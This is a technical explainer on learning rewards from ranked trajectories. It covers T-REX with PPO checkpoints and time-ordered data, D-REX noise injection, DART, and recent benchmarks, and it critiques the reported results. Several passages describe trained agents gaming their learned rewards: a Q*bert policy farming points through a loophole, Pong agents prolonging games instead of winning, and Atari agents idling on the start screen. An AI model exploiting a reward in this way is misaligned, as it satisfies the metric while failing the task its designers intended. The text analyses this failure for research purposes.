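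In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small updates. For most Atari games, they saved a checkpoint every 50 updates. For Seaquest they saved one every 5 updates, because PPO finds a good policy for that game quickly. On the racing game Enduro, PPO scored zero until after update 3,000, and trajectories that all score zero can't be ranked, so they started saving at update 3,100. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) instead selects checkpoints by quality, using robot-arm policies that reach about 20%, 40% and 80% of the agent's final return.

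The last checkpoint to include depends on the dataset's purpose. Experimenters testing extrapolation discard the good trajectories. Someone who only wants the best reward should keep them, because late checkpoints visit the states that a good new policy will visit. Once the agent stops improving, though, further checkpoints add mostly near-duplicates.

Rollouts from the same checkpoint differ only by chance, so with a fixed budget, more checkpoints usually give more variety than more rollouts of each. Chance matters more when trajectories are labelled by the policy that produced them rather than by what happened in them. *O-MAPL* (2025), which deals with teams of agents, labels some of its pairs by whether each trajectory came from a poor, medium or expert dataset. A lucky run by a poor team then ranks below an unlucky run by an expert team, even if the lucky run has the higher return. If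 two policies' expected returns differ by 2, and single returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, such a label ranks the lower-return trajectory higher 36% of the time, or 4% if the expected returns differ by 10.

### T-REX on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Half Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, they trained a PPO agent on the true reward for 500 updates, saved its policy every 5 updates, and recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each saved policy. By their figures, the recordings took 100,000 simulation steps, more than the 64,000 steps of training.

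They then ranked the trajectories by true return and kept only the worst, grouped into overlapping stages of increasing quality. For each stage, they trained a new PPO agent on the reward that T-REX learned from that stage. The table gives the forward distance each policy covered, averaged over five training runs with five rollouts each.

| Robot and stage | Trajectories kept | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | PPO on the true reward |
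|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah 1 | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| Half Cheetah 2 | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| Half Cheetah 3 | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
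| Ant 2 | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

When trajectories were ranked by true return, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, but the quality of the resulting policies varied a lot. Trained on the nine worst Half Cheetah trajectories, it produced a policy that went almost four times as far as the best of them, but only 24% as far as PPO trained on the true reward. With the 24 worst trajectories, it reached 72% of PPO's distance.

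Videos of the Half Cheetah policies suggest why. The original agent learned to crawl before it tried to walk upright. The T-REX policy from stage 1 crawls similarly but faster, while the one from stage 3 has a near-optimal gait. So the stage 1 reward extrapolated to faster movement but not to a better gait.

Exceeding the best demonstration on Hopper is weak evidence that a learned reward has extrapolated. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy so that a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's, also beat the best demonstration at all three Hopper stages, scoring 8.1, 11.0 and 12.6, and it beat T-REX at stage 2. Hopper otherwise looks like the best result, since nine poor trajectories were enough to get within 5% of PPO on the true reward.

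Ant is the clear failure for T-REX. The best of the 40 trajectories covered 54.6, but the T-REX policy covered only 7.3. A form of behavioural cloning that works without recorded actions covered 26.6. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to a weaker correlation between the learned and true returns.

In addition to the learned reward, the new agents received the simulator's standard penalty for large torques, so the experimenters supplied one part of the true reward by hand. That penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the learned part was still necessary.

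### T-REX on Atari games

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 full playthroughs by PPO checkpoints. The reward network received only screen images, with the score and number of lives hidden so that it couldn't use them.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
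| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. But each T-REX score is the best of three random seeds, each averaged over 30 episodes, and picking the best seed requires the true score. If scores were normally distributed across seeds, the best of three would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best seed can hardly explain a sevenfold gain on Breakout, but it might explain much of the gain on Seaquest. However, the best demonstration is the highest of 12 single episodes, which makes it a fairly demanding standard for an average.

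On Pong, the trained policy still loses, though narrowly. Brown and colleagues explain that the learned reward overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured longer games without a significant win or loss. This is unsurprising, since the best game in the dataset was a loss by 6 points and there were no examples of winning. Among losing players, the better ones tend to keep the ball in play for longer, so length of play was probably a spurious feature that rose with the ranking. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent developed its endless volleys under similar conditions, with comparisons only from early training.

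Q\*bert is the reverse case. The learned reward predicted returns poorly for play better than the demonstrations, yet the new policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. A reward can be wrong about most good play and still favour one high-scoring trick, so the high score on Q\*bert is weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

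Poor demonstrations don't explain the score of zero on Hero, since the best one scored 13,235. The player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. The network had learned something relevant, because the screen it rated lowest shows a bomb killing the player's own character. Perhaps the 66 comparisons in one ranking of 12 demonstrations are too few to determine how to weigh so many aims against each other.

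Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX's scores with those of a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 live comparisons. The 2018 method's demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's, but T-REX still scored higher on Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, three of the seven games they had in common. On Pong, the 2018 method scored 19 points higher, which fits the view that live comparisons can correct a policy that has settled into rallying without scoring.

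### The checkpoints need the true reward

All these agents improved because they were training on the true reward, which is missing in practice. Anyone who could make the Half Cheetah checkpoints could keep training and reach 199 instead of 47.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) make a version of this objection in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their method learns from preferences between imagined trajectories, which are lists of feature totals. They compare it with two baselines that learn from checkpoint data, and point out that the baselines have an unfair advantage because a policy trained on the true reward produced that data. They also note that collecting large amounts of bad behaviour can be unsafe in the real world. One of their test problems is giving insulin to a diabetic patient, where running an early checkpoint outside a simulator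 could harm someone.

Their method clearly needed fewer preferences than one baseline and mostly matched or beat the other, so its advantage wasn't decisive. The comparison also has two weaknesses. One baseline had to learn from the concatenated, unscaled features of every step, over as many as 5,760 steps, and the simulated labeller for the imagined trajectories was fitted to trajectories from true-reward checkpoints.

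The T-REX experiments therefore test how well the method learns a reward once ranked attempts exist. Using the method on a real task requires another source of attempts.

### Watching someone else learn

Sometimes another agent is already learning the task, and an observer can record it without knowing its reward. If the agent improves, its later attempts should be better, so timestamps can replace the ranking. Brown and colleagues tested this by sorting the same MuJoCo trajectories by when PPO produced them. In the table, the resulting policies beat those from the true ranking in four cases and did worse in the other four. They also beat the best demonstration in seven of eight cases. Results were sometimes less stable. At Half Cheetah stage 3, the standard deviation was 57.4, compared with 3.8 with the true ranking.

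This test removed the true reward only from the labels. The PPO agent still trained on it, and the experimenters used true returns to pick the worst trajectories for each stage.

There are also limits to what any observer can infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, at first assuming only that the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is the learner's most recent one, but can't in general recover the rest of the reward. The proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This is optimal if only that action is rewarded, but also if every action gets the same reward, which is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described.

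The observer can do better if the learner keeps making mistakes and makes costly ones less often. Suppose it comes to choose each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where $\beta$ is known. In a problem with a single state, the observer can estimate the reward from the share of the time $p(a)$ that the learner chooses each action:

$$\hat R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(a) + \text{constant}.$$

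With $\beta = 1$, an action chosen 60% of the time is worth $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ more than one chosen 20% of the time.

These observers count actions and don't assume that later attempts are better, so the theorems don't apply directly to T-REX. But an unchanging learner like the one in the proof is a problem for T-REX too, because once a learner stops improving, the order of its attempts is arbitrary and training on that order adds false labels. A time-ordered dataset should therefore end when the learner stops improving, or pair only attempts that are far apart in time.

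Other methods use more detail about how the learner changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for a reward that explains each successive update of the learner's policy, and assumes that the observer can see the policy's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only trajectories, but assumes that the learning rate is known and small. Both sets of assumptions are plausible when the learner is software, but much less so when it is a person.

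### Human learners

People can produce trajectories without anyone writing down a reward, because they have their own idea of what they want. Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on novice human play from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, using 12 games with different scores for each title. The policies beat the best human game on three of five titles: 6,869 against 875 on Q\*bert, 1,092 against 470 on Space Invaders, and 20,000 against 4,210 on Video Pinball. On Ms Pacman the policy scored 551, below the novices' average of 818, and on Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero against a human best of 2,600. Both games involve mazes and competing aims, like Hero. The policy scores are again the best of three seeds.

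So human play can replace checkpoints as a source of behaviour, at least in some games, but the ranking still came from the true game scores. Brown and colleagues did not test human play ranked by time, which would answer the objection most fully.

Ranking recordings of people by time may well be harder than ranking PPO checkpoints by time, because people get tired and try things out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who explores several film genres before deciding that they like thrillers best. Ranking those choices by date would put a comedy watched in the second week above one watched in the first, although the order may reflect only curiosity. Asking people to rank the recordings avoids this problem but takes up their time.

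### Policies trained for other tasks

A laboratory often has policies trained on related tasks whose rewards are easy to write. It can reuse their trajectories for a new task even if the old rewards don't suit it, because the new ranking determines what the reward network learns. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* trains a separate agent for each position that a robot arm has to reach, using the true reward for each. The paper doesn't use these agents to learn a reward for an unrelated task, but a collection like this could be reused that way.

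Suppose the arm must reach a new, unknown target, and the true reward depends only on the arm's final distance from it. If a person prefers an attempt that ended at A to one that ended at B, the target must lie on A's side of the plane halfway between them. Comparing attempts that end all around the target can narrow down its position quickly, even if none of them reaches it.

This works because the old tasks vary in the feature that matters for the new one. If the new task also required the arm to move gently, and every old policy moved at full speed, the collection would provide no evidence about gentleness. Someone also has to rank the attempts again for the new task, because an arm that gets better at reaching A may be moving further from the new target.

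### Checkpoint and replay data in current benchmarks

Recent preference benchmarks still rely heavily on partly trained agents. One common source is the medium-replay data in D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these data as the replay buffer of a partially trained policy. A replay buffer stores the steps an agent takes during training, so it covers every stage of the agent's improvement without separate rollouts. The paper uses human labels for the Hopper replay data and labels computed from the true reward for its other datasets. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) also uses human-labelled preferences on D4RL tasks. Human labels make the ranking more realistic, but the behaviour being ranked still comes from the same agents.

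For robot-arm tasks, *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) collects trajectories from checkpoints that succeed about 20% and 50% of the time, with some noise added to their actions. When only the dataset changed, the performance of an existing method, Contrastive Preference Learning, varied significantly, while the paper's own method kept performing well. Contrastive Preference Learning trains a policy directly from preferences, so this doesn't directly test learned rewards, but it shows that the choice of checkpoints can affect a comparison between methods.

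High scores on such data can also be misleading. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses medium-replay data for robot arms, warns that algorithms trained on a fixed dataset can perform well even with completely wrong rewards. These algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which may already be good. A sensible check is to train the same algorithm with a random or constant reward and see how much worse it does.

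*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses data from agents that explored without any task reward, which it describes as a challenging, low-quality setting. Collecting these data does not require the true reward, so the objection to checkpoints does not apply, but the agents may rarely perform well.

### What one training run leaves out

All the copies from one training run follow a single path of improvement. If each update improved every feature in fixed proportion, the copies would be like the proportional runs in the earlier example, and saving more of them would not rule out any more rewards. In real runs the proportions change, as when the Half Cheetah agent went from crawling to walking, but features such as speed and posture can still improve together for long stretches.

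A second training run from a different random start may produce different behavior. Suppose the earlier trajectories, with distance and time upright of (4, 4), (7, 7) and (10, 10), come from three checkpoints of one agent, and the true weights are (2, 1). A second agent learns to slide along the ground, and its checkpoints reach (2, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 0). Comparisons among the first agent's trajectories leave 180 degrees of possible reward directions. Adding comparisons among the second agent's trajectories reduces this to 135 degrees. Ranking all six trajectories together reduces it to 31 degrees, because only comparisons between the two agents show how much being upright is worth.

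Timestamps can be used to rank one learner's attempts, but they don't show whether a slow learner's tenth attempt is better than a fast learner's fifth. To benefit from several runs, someone has to compare attempts across them.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) sample segments from 20 checkpoints of four expert models in each environment to ensure diversity. The pairs cover a wide range of returns, but the researchers consider the learned rewards well defined only for trajectories like those in the dataset, and don't expect new policies to surpass the experts easily. Their results mostly match this expectation. On Ant, policies trained with the learned rewards did significantly worse than those trained with the true reward.

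Adding more runs can't remove the bias that comes from training every agent on the same true reward. Behaviour that this reward punishes tends to disappear early in every run, and agents have no incentive to explore bizarre movements that earn nothing. A new policy trained on a slightly wrong learned reward may earn a lot from those movements, and the checkpoints will contain few comparisons that could have taught the reward model to score them low.

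## Injecting noise into a cloned policy

Someone without the true reward can't use it to train checkpoints, but may have a few recordings of a person or program attempting the task. D-REX turns these recordings into a ranked dataset by copying the demonstrator and then making the copy worse through noise injection, which replaces some of its actions with random ones. It ranks trajectories with more noise lower, so nobody has to compare them.

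### The algorithm

Brown and colleagues start from unranked demonstrations and proceed as follows.

1. Fit a policy $\pi_{BC}$ to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a noise schedule, which is a list of noise levels $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1.
3. Run the clone several times at each level. At every step it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own choice otherwise.
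4. For any two trajectories from different levels, label the one with less noise as better. Trajectories from the same level count as equal.
5. Fit a reward network to these pairs, exactly as in T-REX.
6. Train a new policy on the learned reward by reinforcement learning.

For two MuJoCo robots, Half Cheetah and Hopper, the policy was cloned from one demonstration of 1,000 steps and run five times at each of 20 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95. Each torque in a random action was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For each of seven Atari games, the policy was cloned from ten demonstrations and run 20 times at each of five noise levels: 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Both schedules produce 100 trajectories per robot or game. Excluding pairs with the same noise level, this gives 4,750 ranked pairs for MuJoCo and 4,000 for Atari.

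Adding noise is meant to show which features matter. A feature that is more common in noisy trajectories probably lowers the true reward, and one that is more common in clean trajectories probably raises it. A feature equally common at every noise level probably has no effect, so the network can ignore it. Earlier methods compared demonstrations with random or perturbed trajectories. Brown and colleagues describe these methods as a special case of this approach, with a single noise level and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

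The *D-REX Project Page* notes that no step requires a particular algorithm, so users can substitute other methods for imitation, for degrading the policy or for learning from preferences.

### How many mistakes noise adds

The method depends on noise making the clone worse. Brown and colleagues analyse this by counting suboptimal actions. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the clone picks the best action in a state, and let $|A|$ be the number of available actions.

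Where the clone would choose correctly, the noisy policy errs only if it draws a random action and the draw misses the best one, which has probability $\epsilon(|A|-1)/|A|$. Where the clone would choose wrongly, the noisy policy errs if it follows the clone, with probability $1-\epsilon$, or if it draws at random and misses. Weighting the two cases by $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ gives the probability of a mistake at each step:

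$$p_\epsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

When there are many actions, a randomly chosen one is almost always wrong, so this simplifies to $p_\epsilon \approx 1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$. A clone that chooses the correct action 60% of the time then makes the following number of mistakes in 1,000 steps.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes | 400 | 550 | 700 | 850 | 1,000 |

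If mistakes at different steps are independent, the number of mistakes in one trajectory has a standard deviation of at most 16, so trajectories from different columns will almost never be ranked in the wrong order. Rankings are less reliable when noise levels are close. At levels of 0 and 0.05, the expected counts are 400 and 430, and the noisier trajectory will contain fewer mistakes about 9% of the time. This may be why Brown and colleagues discarded MuJoCo pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which they say stabilised reward learning. Their rule keeps 2,625 of the 4,750 pairs.

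In the exact formula, the probability of a mistake changes linearly with $\epsilon$, by a total of $\beta - 1/|A|$ as $\epsilon$ rises from 0 to 1. So noise adds mistakes only if $\beta$, the clone's probability of picking the best action, is higher than chance, $1/|A|$. Brown and colleagues don't state the condition this way, but it follows from their formula. In a game with four actions, a clone that is right 60% of the time goes from 400 mistakes per 1,000 actions to 750 as $\epsilon$ rises from 0 to 1. One that is right only 20% of the time goes from 800 to 750, so ranking its trajectories by noise would put them in the wrong order.

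Brown and colleagues state a similar condition, that the clone must perform significantly better than a completely random policy. Decent demonstrations don't guarantee this, because a clone can be much worse than the demonstrations it was fitted to.

### From mistakes to returns

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each state has exactly one best action.
- The clone is equally likely to be right in every state.
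- The states along a trajectory are independent of each other, so a mistake doesn't lead to further mistakes.
- The set of actions is finite, and large if one uses the simpler formula.
- Every trajectory has the same fixed length.

The MuJoCo robots don't fit the fourth assumption, since torques are continuous and neither the clone nor a random draw will ever match the best torque exactly. To apply the assumption, one would have to count any torque close enough to the best one as correct. Even if all the assumptions held, the result would be about the number of mistakes, and a trajectory with more mistakes has a lower return only if each mistake lowers the return by roughly the same amount. Steering slightly wide on an empty road, for example, lowers it much less than doing so next to a lorry.

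Brown and colleagues drop the independence assumption in a corollary that adapts a known result on compounding errors. For a task of $T$ steps it reads

$$J(\pi_{BC}(\cdot\mid\epsilon)) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\big(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\big).$$

The inequality makes sense only if $J$ is a cost here, although it is a return in the rest of their paper. If $J$ were a return, the inequality would only limit how much better than optimal a noisy clone could be. With $J$ as a cost, it limits how much worse the clone can be, and this upper bound rises with noise. But a higher upper bound doesn't prove that the actual cost is higher. The bound is also very loose. With $\beta = 0.6$ and 1,000 steps, it allows an extra cost of 400,000 without noise and 1,000,000 at full noise. If each step can cost at most 1, the usual assumption in results of this kind, the total can't exceed 1,000. The bound is therefore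 informative only for policies that make a mistake less than once in 1,000 steps.

The evidence for a steady decline is empirical. Brown and colleagues plotted the clone's true return against the noise level for both robots and all seven games. With little noise, the clone tended to perform about as well as the average demonstration. As the noise increased, its return fell nearly steadily to the level of random play. These returns are averages over 5 rollouts per noise level for the robots and 20 for the games, so a single trajectory can still have a higher return than one generated with less noise.

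### Spacing the noise levels

Evenly spaced noise levels don't produce evenly spaced quality, just as evenly spaced checkpoints don't. Suppose a hopping robot's cloned policy never falls without noise, but each random action has a 1 in 20 chance of toppling the robot and ending the episode. Episodes last all 1,000 steps without noise, but average 367 steps at a noise level of 0.05, 80 at 0.25, 40 at 0.5, and 21 at 0.95. With the MuJoCo schedule, episodes would average 100 steps or fewer at 16 of the 20 levels, so most of the dataset would show a robot that falls over almost at once.

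Levels of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 would give average lengths of 787, 632, 367, 199 and 80 steps, which is a much better spread. One can find such levels without the true reward by running the clone a few times at each candidate level and measuring something visible, such as how long it stays up. However, concentrating the schedule at low noise makes neighbouring levels harder to tell apart.

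### Results

Brown and colleagues trained PPO on the learned rewards for 1 million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on the games. They used three random seeds and reported the best seed's result, averaged over 20 rollouts. The table gives true returns, with standard deviations in brackets for D-REX.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning alone | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
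| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 (1,574) | 944 | 2,700 |
| Half Cheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 (96) | −116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 (2,222) | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 (16.5) | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 (88.4) | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 (9.8) | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 (7,434) | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 (4) | 530 | 554 |
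| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 (501) | 426 | 365 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, a strong result for a method that received no rankings or rewards. However, we should be much more confident in some of these gains than in others.

The most impressive result is on Half Cheetah. The cloned policy averaged −116, which is worse than a robot that never moves, yet the D-REX policy scored five times as much as the demonstration. Even a poor clone can produce a useful ranking, as long as adding noise makes it perform worse.

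The Hopper result is much less certain. D-REX averaged 2,072 against 1,168 for the best demonstration, but the standard deviation was 1,574. If returns were normally distributed, more than a quarter of the policy's runs would score below the best demonstration. GAIL, which doesn't use rankings, scored higher on average.

On Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points, so its score, like T-REX's, is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

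On Pong, D-REX trained a policy that lost, using demonstrations from a player that won on average. Cloning alone did much better. Noise probably makes a player miss the ball and lose sooner, so longer games would rank higher, even though a very good player wins quickly. T-REX's reward for Pong also favoured long games.

Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration across the Atari games, excluding Q\*bert. That average includes a change of −168% for Pong, but percentage changes mean little when scores can be negative. Without Pong, the average is 81%, and more than half of that comes from Beam Rider.

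D-REX's worst score in a single game was higher than the demonstrator's in every Atari title except Pong, for example 2,916 against 900 on Beam Rider and 152 against 37 on Enduro. On Pong, its worst score was −21, the lowest possible. The paper doesn't report worst cases for the robots, though Hopper's would have been interesting.

The published scores can't show how much D-REX loses by ranking trajectories by noise instead of true return, because its demonstrations had a higher average score than T-REX's in all seven games compared. D-REX scored higher than T-REX on Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders and lower on the other four. The comparison didn't include Hero, on which T-REX scored zero.

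Brown and colleagues generated the demonstrations with PPO agents they had partly trained on the true reward. D-REX depends on that reward far less than a series of ranked checkpoints does, because the demonstrations could come from any source. But the experiments didn't include human demonstrators, whose mistakes may be harder to clone.

### Clones that get stuck and agents that sit still

The lowest noise level on Atari is 0.02 because a clone without any noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press a button to release a new ball after losing one. A deterministic clone that fails to press it once will see the same screen again and make the same choice indefinitely. An occasional random action gets the game going again. Without noise, the highest-ranked recordings in the dataset could contain hundreds of frames with no ball in play.

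The second repair concerns the new policy. Brown and colleagues found that the learned function often gave the agent a small positive reward just for staying alive. They had also passed the reward through a sigmoid function, which maps every value to between 0 and 1, so no state could earn a penalty. As a result, some agents stayed on the start screen and collected small rewards almost indefinitely.

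To prevent this, they added four idle trajectories for each game, in which the player did nothing for 500 steps, and ranked them below everything else. The robot that stands still in the earlier two-feature example serves the same purpose. A few trajectories unlike those the noisy clone usually produced were enough to keep the learned reward from favoring an unwanted policy.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that ranking idle trajectories last puts some human knowledge into the reward. They argue that doing nothing is usually worse than attempting the task, but note that it may be the best choice in extremely risky settings. Doing nothing can also be better than a poor attempt. On Half Cheetah, a robot that stands still has a return of about zero, so ranking it below a cloned policy that averages −116 would add false labels. Brown and colleagues used idle trajectories only on Atari.

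### A reward for staying alive

In many Atari games, better players also survive longer. A reward that is always positive could therefore produce high scores even if the reward network had learned nothing about the game. Brown and colleagues tested this by training PPO with a reward of 1 for every step.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
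| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX outscored the constant reward in every game except Pong, so it had learned more than a bonus for survival. But the constant reward also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and reached about three quarters of D-REX's score on each. Beating the demonstrator on these games is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything from the ranking.

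In Enduro and Seaquest, which look like its clearest successes, D-REX had an advantage besides the noise ranking. A player who does nothing in these games can make an episode last arbitrarily long, so the constant reward gave the agent no reason to play. D-REX had the idle trajectories to discourage this behaviour, but the constant reward had no equivalent. A fairer comparison would add a penalty for idling to the constant reward. If D-REX still won by a wide margin, the noise ranking would deserve the credit.

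There was no such test for the robots. It would matter for Hopper, where falling ends the episode and the standard reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up, but less for Half Cheetah, whose episodes have a fixed length, so a constant reward gives every policy the same return.

### Noise during the demonstration

Researchers were already adding noise to demonstrations for a different purpose. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) injects noise while the demonstrator is still in control. These small disturbances push the demonstrator off course, so the recordings include recoveries. Without them, a cloned policy would have no examples of how to recover when it drifts.

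The noise should resemble the errors that the clone will make. Laskey and colleagues collect some demonstrations, train a clone $\hat\pi$, and measure how its actions differ from those of the demonstrator, $\pi^*$. For Gaussian noise, the best-fitting covariance matrix is the average of

$$\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^\top$$

over the steps of the demonstrations. They then scale this matrix to the size of error they expect from the final robot, collect more demonstrations with the new noise, and retrain. With a discrete set of actions, the best-fitting noise level is simply the share of steps on which the clone and the demonstrator disagree.

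In the main test with human supervisors, four people taught a robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle. Robots trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary behavioural cloning. Doubling the noise setting reduced the success rate to 72%, perhaps because the disturbances were too large for the supervisors to handle. *DART*, an article for general readers (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017), also describes a bed-making robot. With unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot spread the sheet over 97% of it after training with DART and 63% after ordinary cloning.

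DART and D-REX use noise for opposite ends:

| | DART | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts under the noise | The demonstrator | The clone |
| Amount of noise | Small, matched to the clone's errors | From little or none up to almost entirely random |
| Intended effect | Good behaviour with recoveries | Behaviour of graded quality |
| What learns from the data | A policy | A reward |

DART's trajectories would make a poor ranked dataset on their own because the demonstrator corrects for the noise. On the simulated Humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's total reward by only 5%. D-REX needs noise that the policy can't undo, which makes it hard to use outside a simulator. A physical robot taking random actions three quarters of the time could damage itself or hurt someone.

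DART could produce a better clone for D-REX to degrade. This should widen the range of quality that the ranked dataset can cover, which runs from random behaviour to the clone's performance.

DART's careful fitting may not be necessary. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, is enough to stop errors from growing exponentially, as long as the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. This method doesn't need repeated rounds with the demonstrator. In their Humanoid experiments, this noise worked reliably, while DART sometimes did worse because it shaped the noise too aggressively.

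Laskey and colleagues had found the opposite, that noise equal in all directions performed poorly and led to unsafe policies. But they didn't tune that noise, and its standard deviation of 1 is very large on Half Cheetah, where torques run from −1 to 1. The two papers may therefore disagree less about the shape of the noise than about its size.

### Sustained and structured noise

D-REX draws each random action independently of the last, so the disturbances largely cancel out. A torque drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58, but the average of 25 independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.12, so the robot mostly shakes around its usual path. If D-REX instead drew one random torque and held it for 25 steps, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.58, and the robot would move a long way in one direction.

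Sustained noise should therefore reach states that independent noise misses. For example, holding a car's wheel to the left for a second moves it into the next lane, while small, rapid steering changes leave it in its own. Independent noise also makes every low-ranked trajectory jerky, so smoothness may become a spurious feature. Adding some trajectories with sustained noise would weaken the correlation between smoothness and rank.

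The two kinds of noise need separate rankings, though, because their noise levels can't be reliably compared. A policy that takes random actions 20% of the time in long bursts may do much worse than one that takes them 30% of the time in single steps.

Noise can also be larger in some directions than in others. In the bed-making task, DART added more noise along the horizontal direction of the bed, because the position of the sheet's edge varied more in that direction and the robot made larger errors there. Laskey and colleagues wanted future noise models to also capture how a robot's errors develop over time.

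*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) estimates separate noise for each time step from the differences between policy and expert. A single estimate for the whole task can hide how the errors change over time. Suppose a robot arm errs only sideways while reaching and only vertically while lifting, with a variance of 4 in each case. If the two phases are equally long, the errors average to a variance of 2 in both directions throughout. The arm would then receive vertical disturbances while reaching, when it makes no vertical errors.

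D-REX could use this idea by fitting the noise to the clone's typical errors and then multiplying it by 1, 2, 4 and so on to create the levels. The trajectories would stay closer to mistakes a trained policy might make. But fitting the noise requires knowing what the demonstrator would have done, and a fixed set of recordings provides this information only for the states the demonstrator visited.

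### Noise and ranking in recent work

Recent robotics work mostly uses noise to broaden a policy's training data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) lists methods that perturb existing demonstrations and compute corrective actions for them, and others that add noise to actions or observations so that later reinforcement learning starts from more varied behaviour. Its own method learns the joint distribution of observations and actions and generates new pairs from it, so no one has to design the noise by hand.

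*NoisyGRPO* (2025) uses a similar technique to train language models that reason about images. For each rollout, it draws a noise level between 0 and 1 and adds that much noise to the input image, which can range from clean to almost pure static. This resembles a D-REX noise schedule, but the noise is applied to the model's input rather than its actions, and its purpose is exploration.

*Beyond Policy Rollouts* (2026) mixes ordinary answers from a language model with answers produced under noise, and computes a reward for each. It keeps the noisy answers whose rewards are furthest above or below the average for the same question. Because rewards are available, the method doesn't need to assume, as D-REX does, that noise does harm. Noise can improve an answer, and the method benefits when it does, whereas D-REX would give that answer a low rank.

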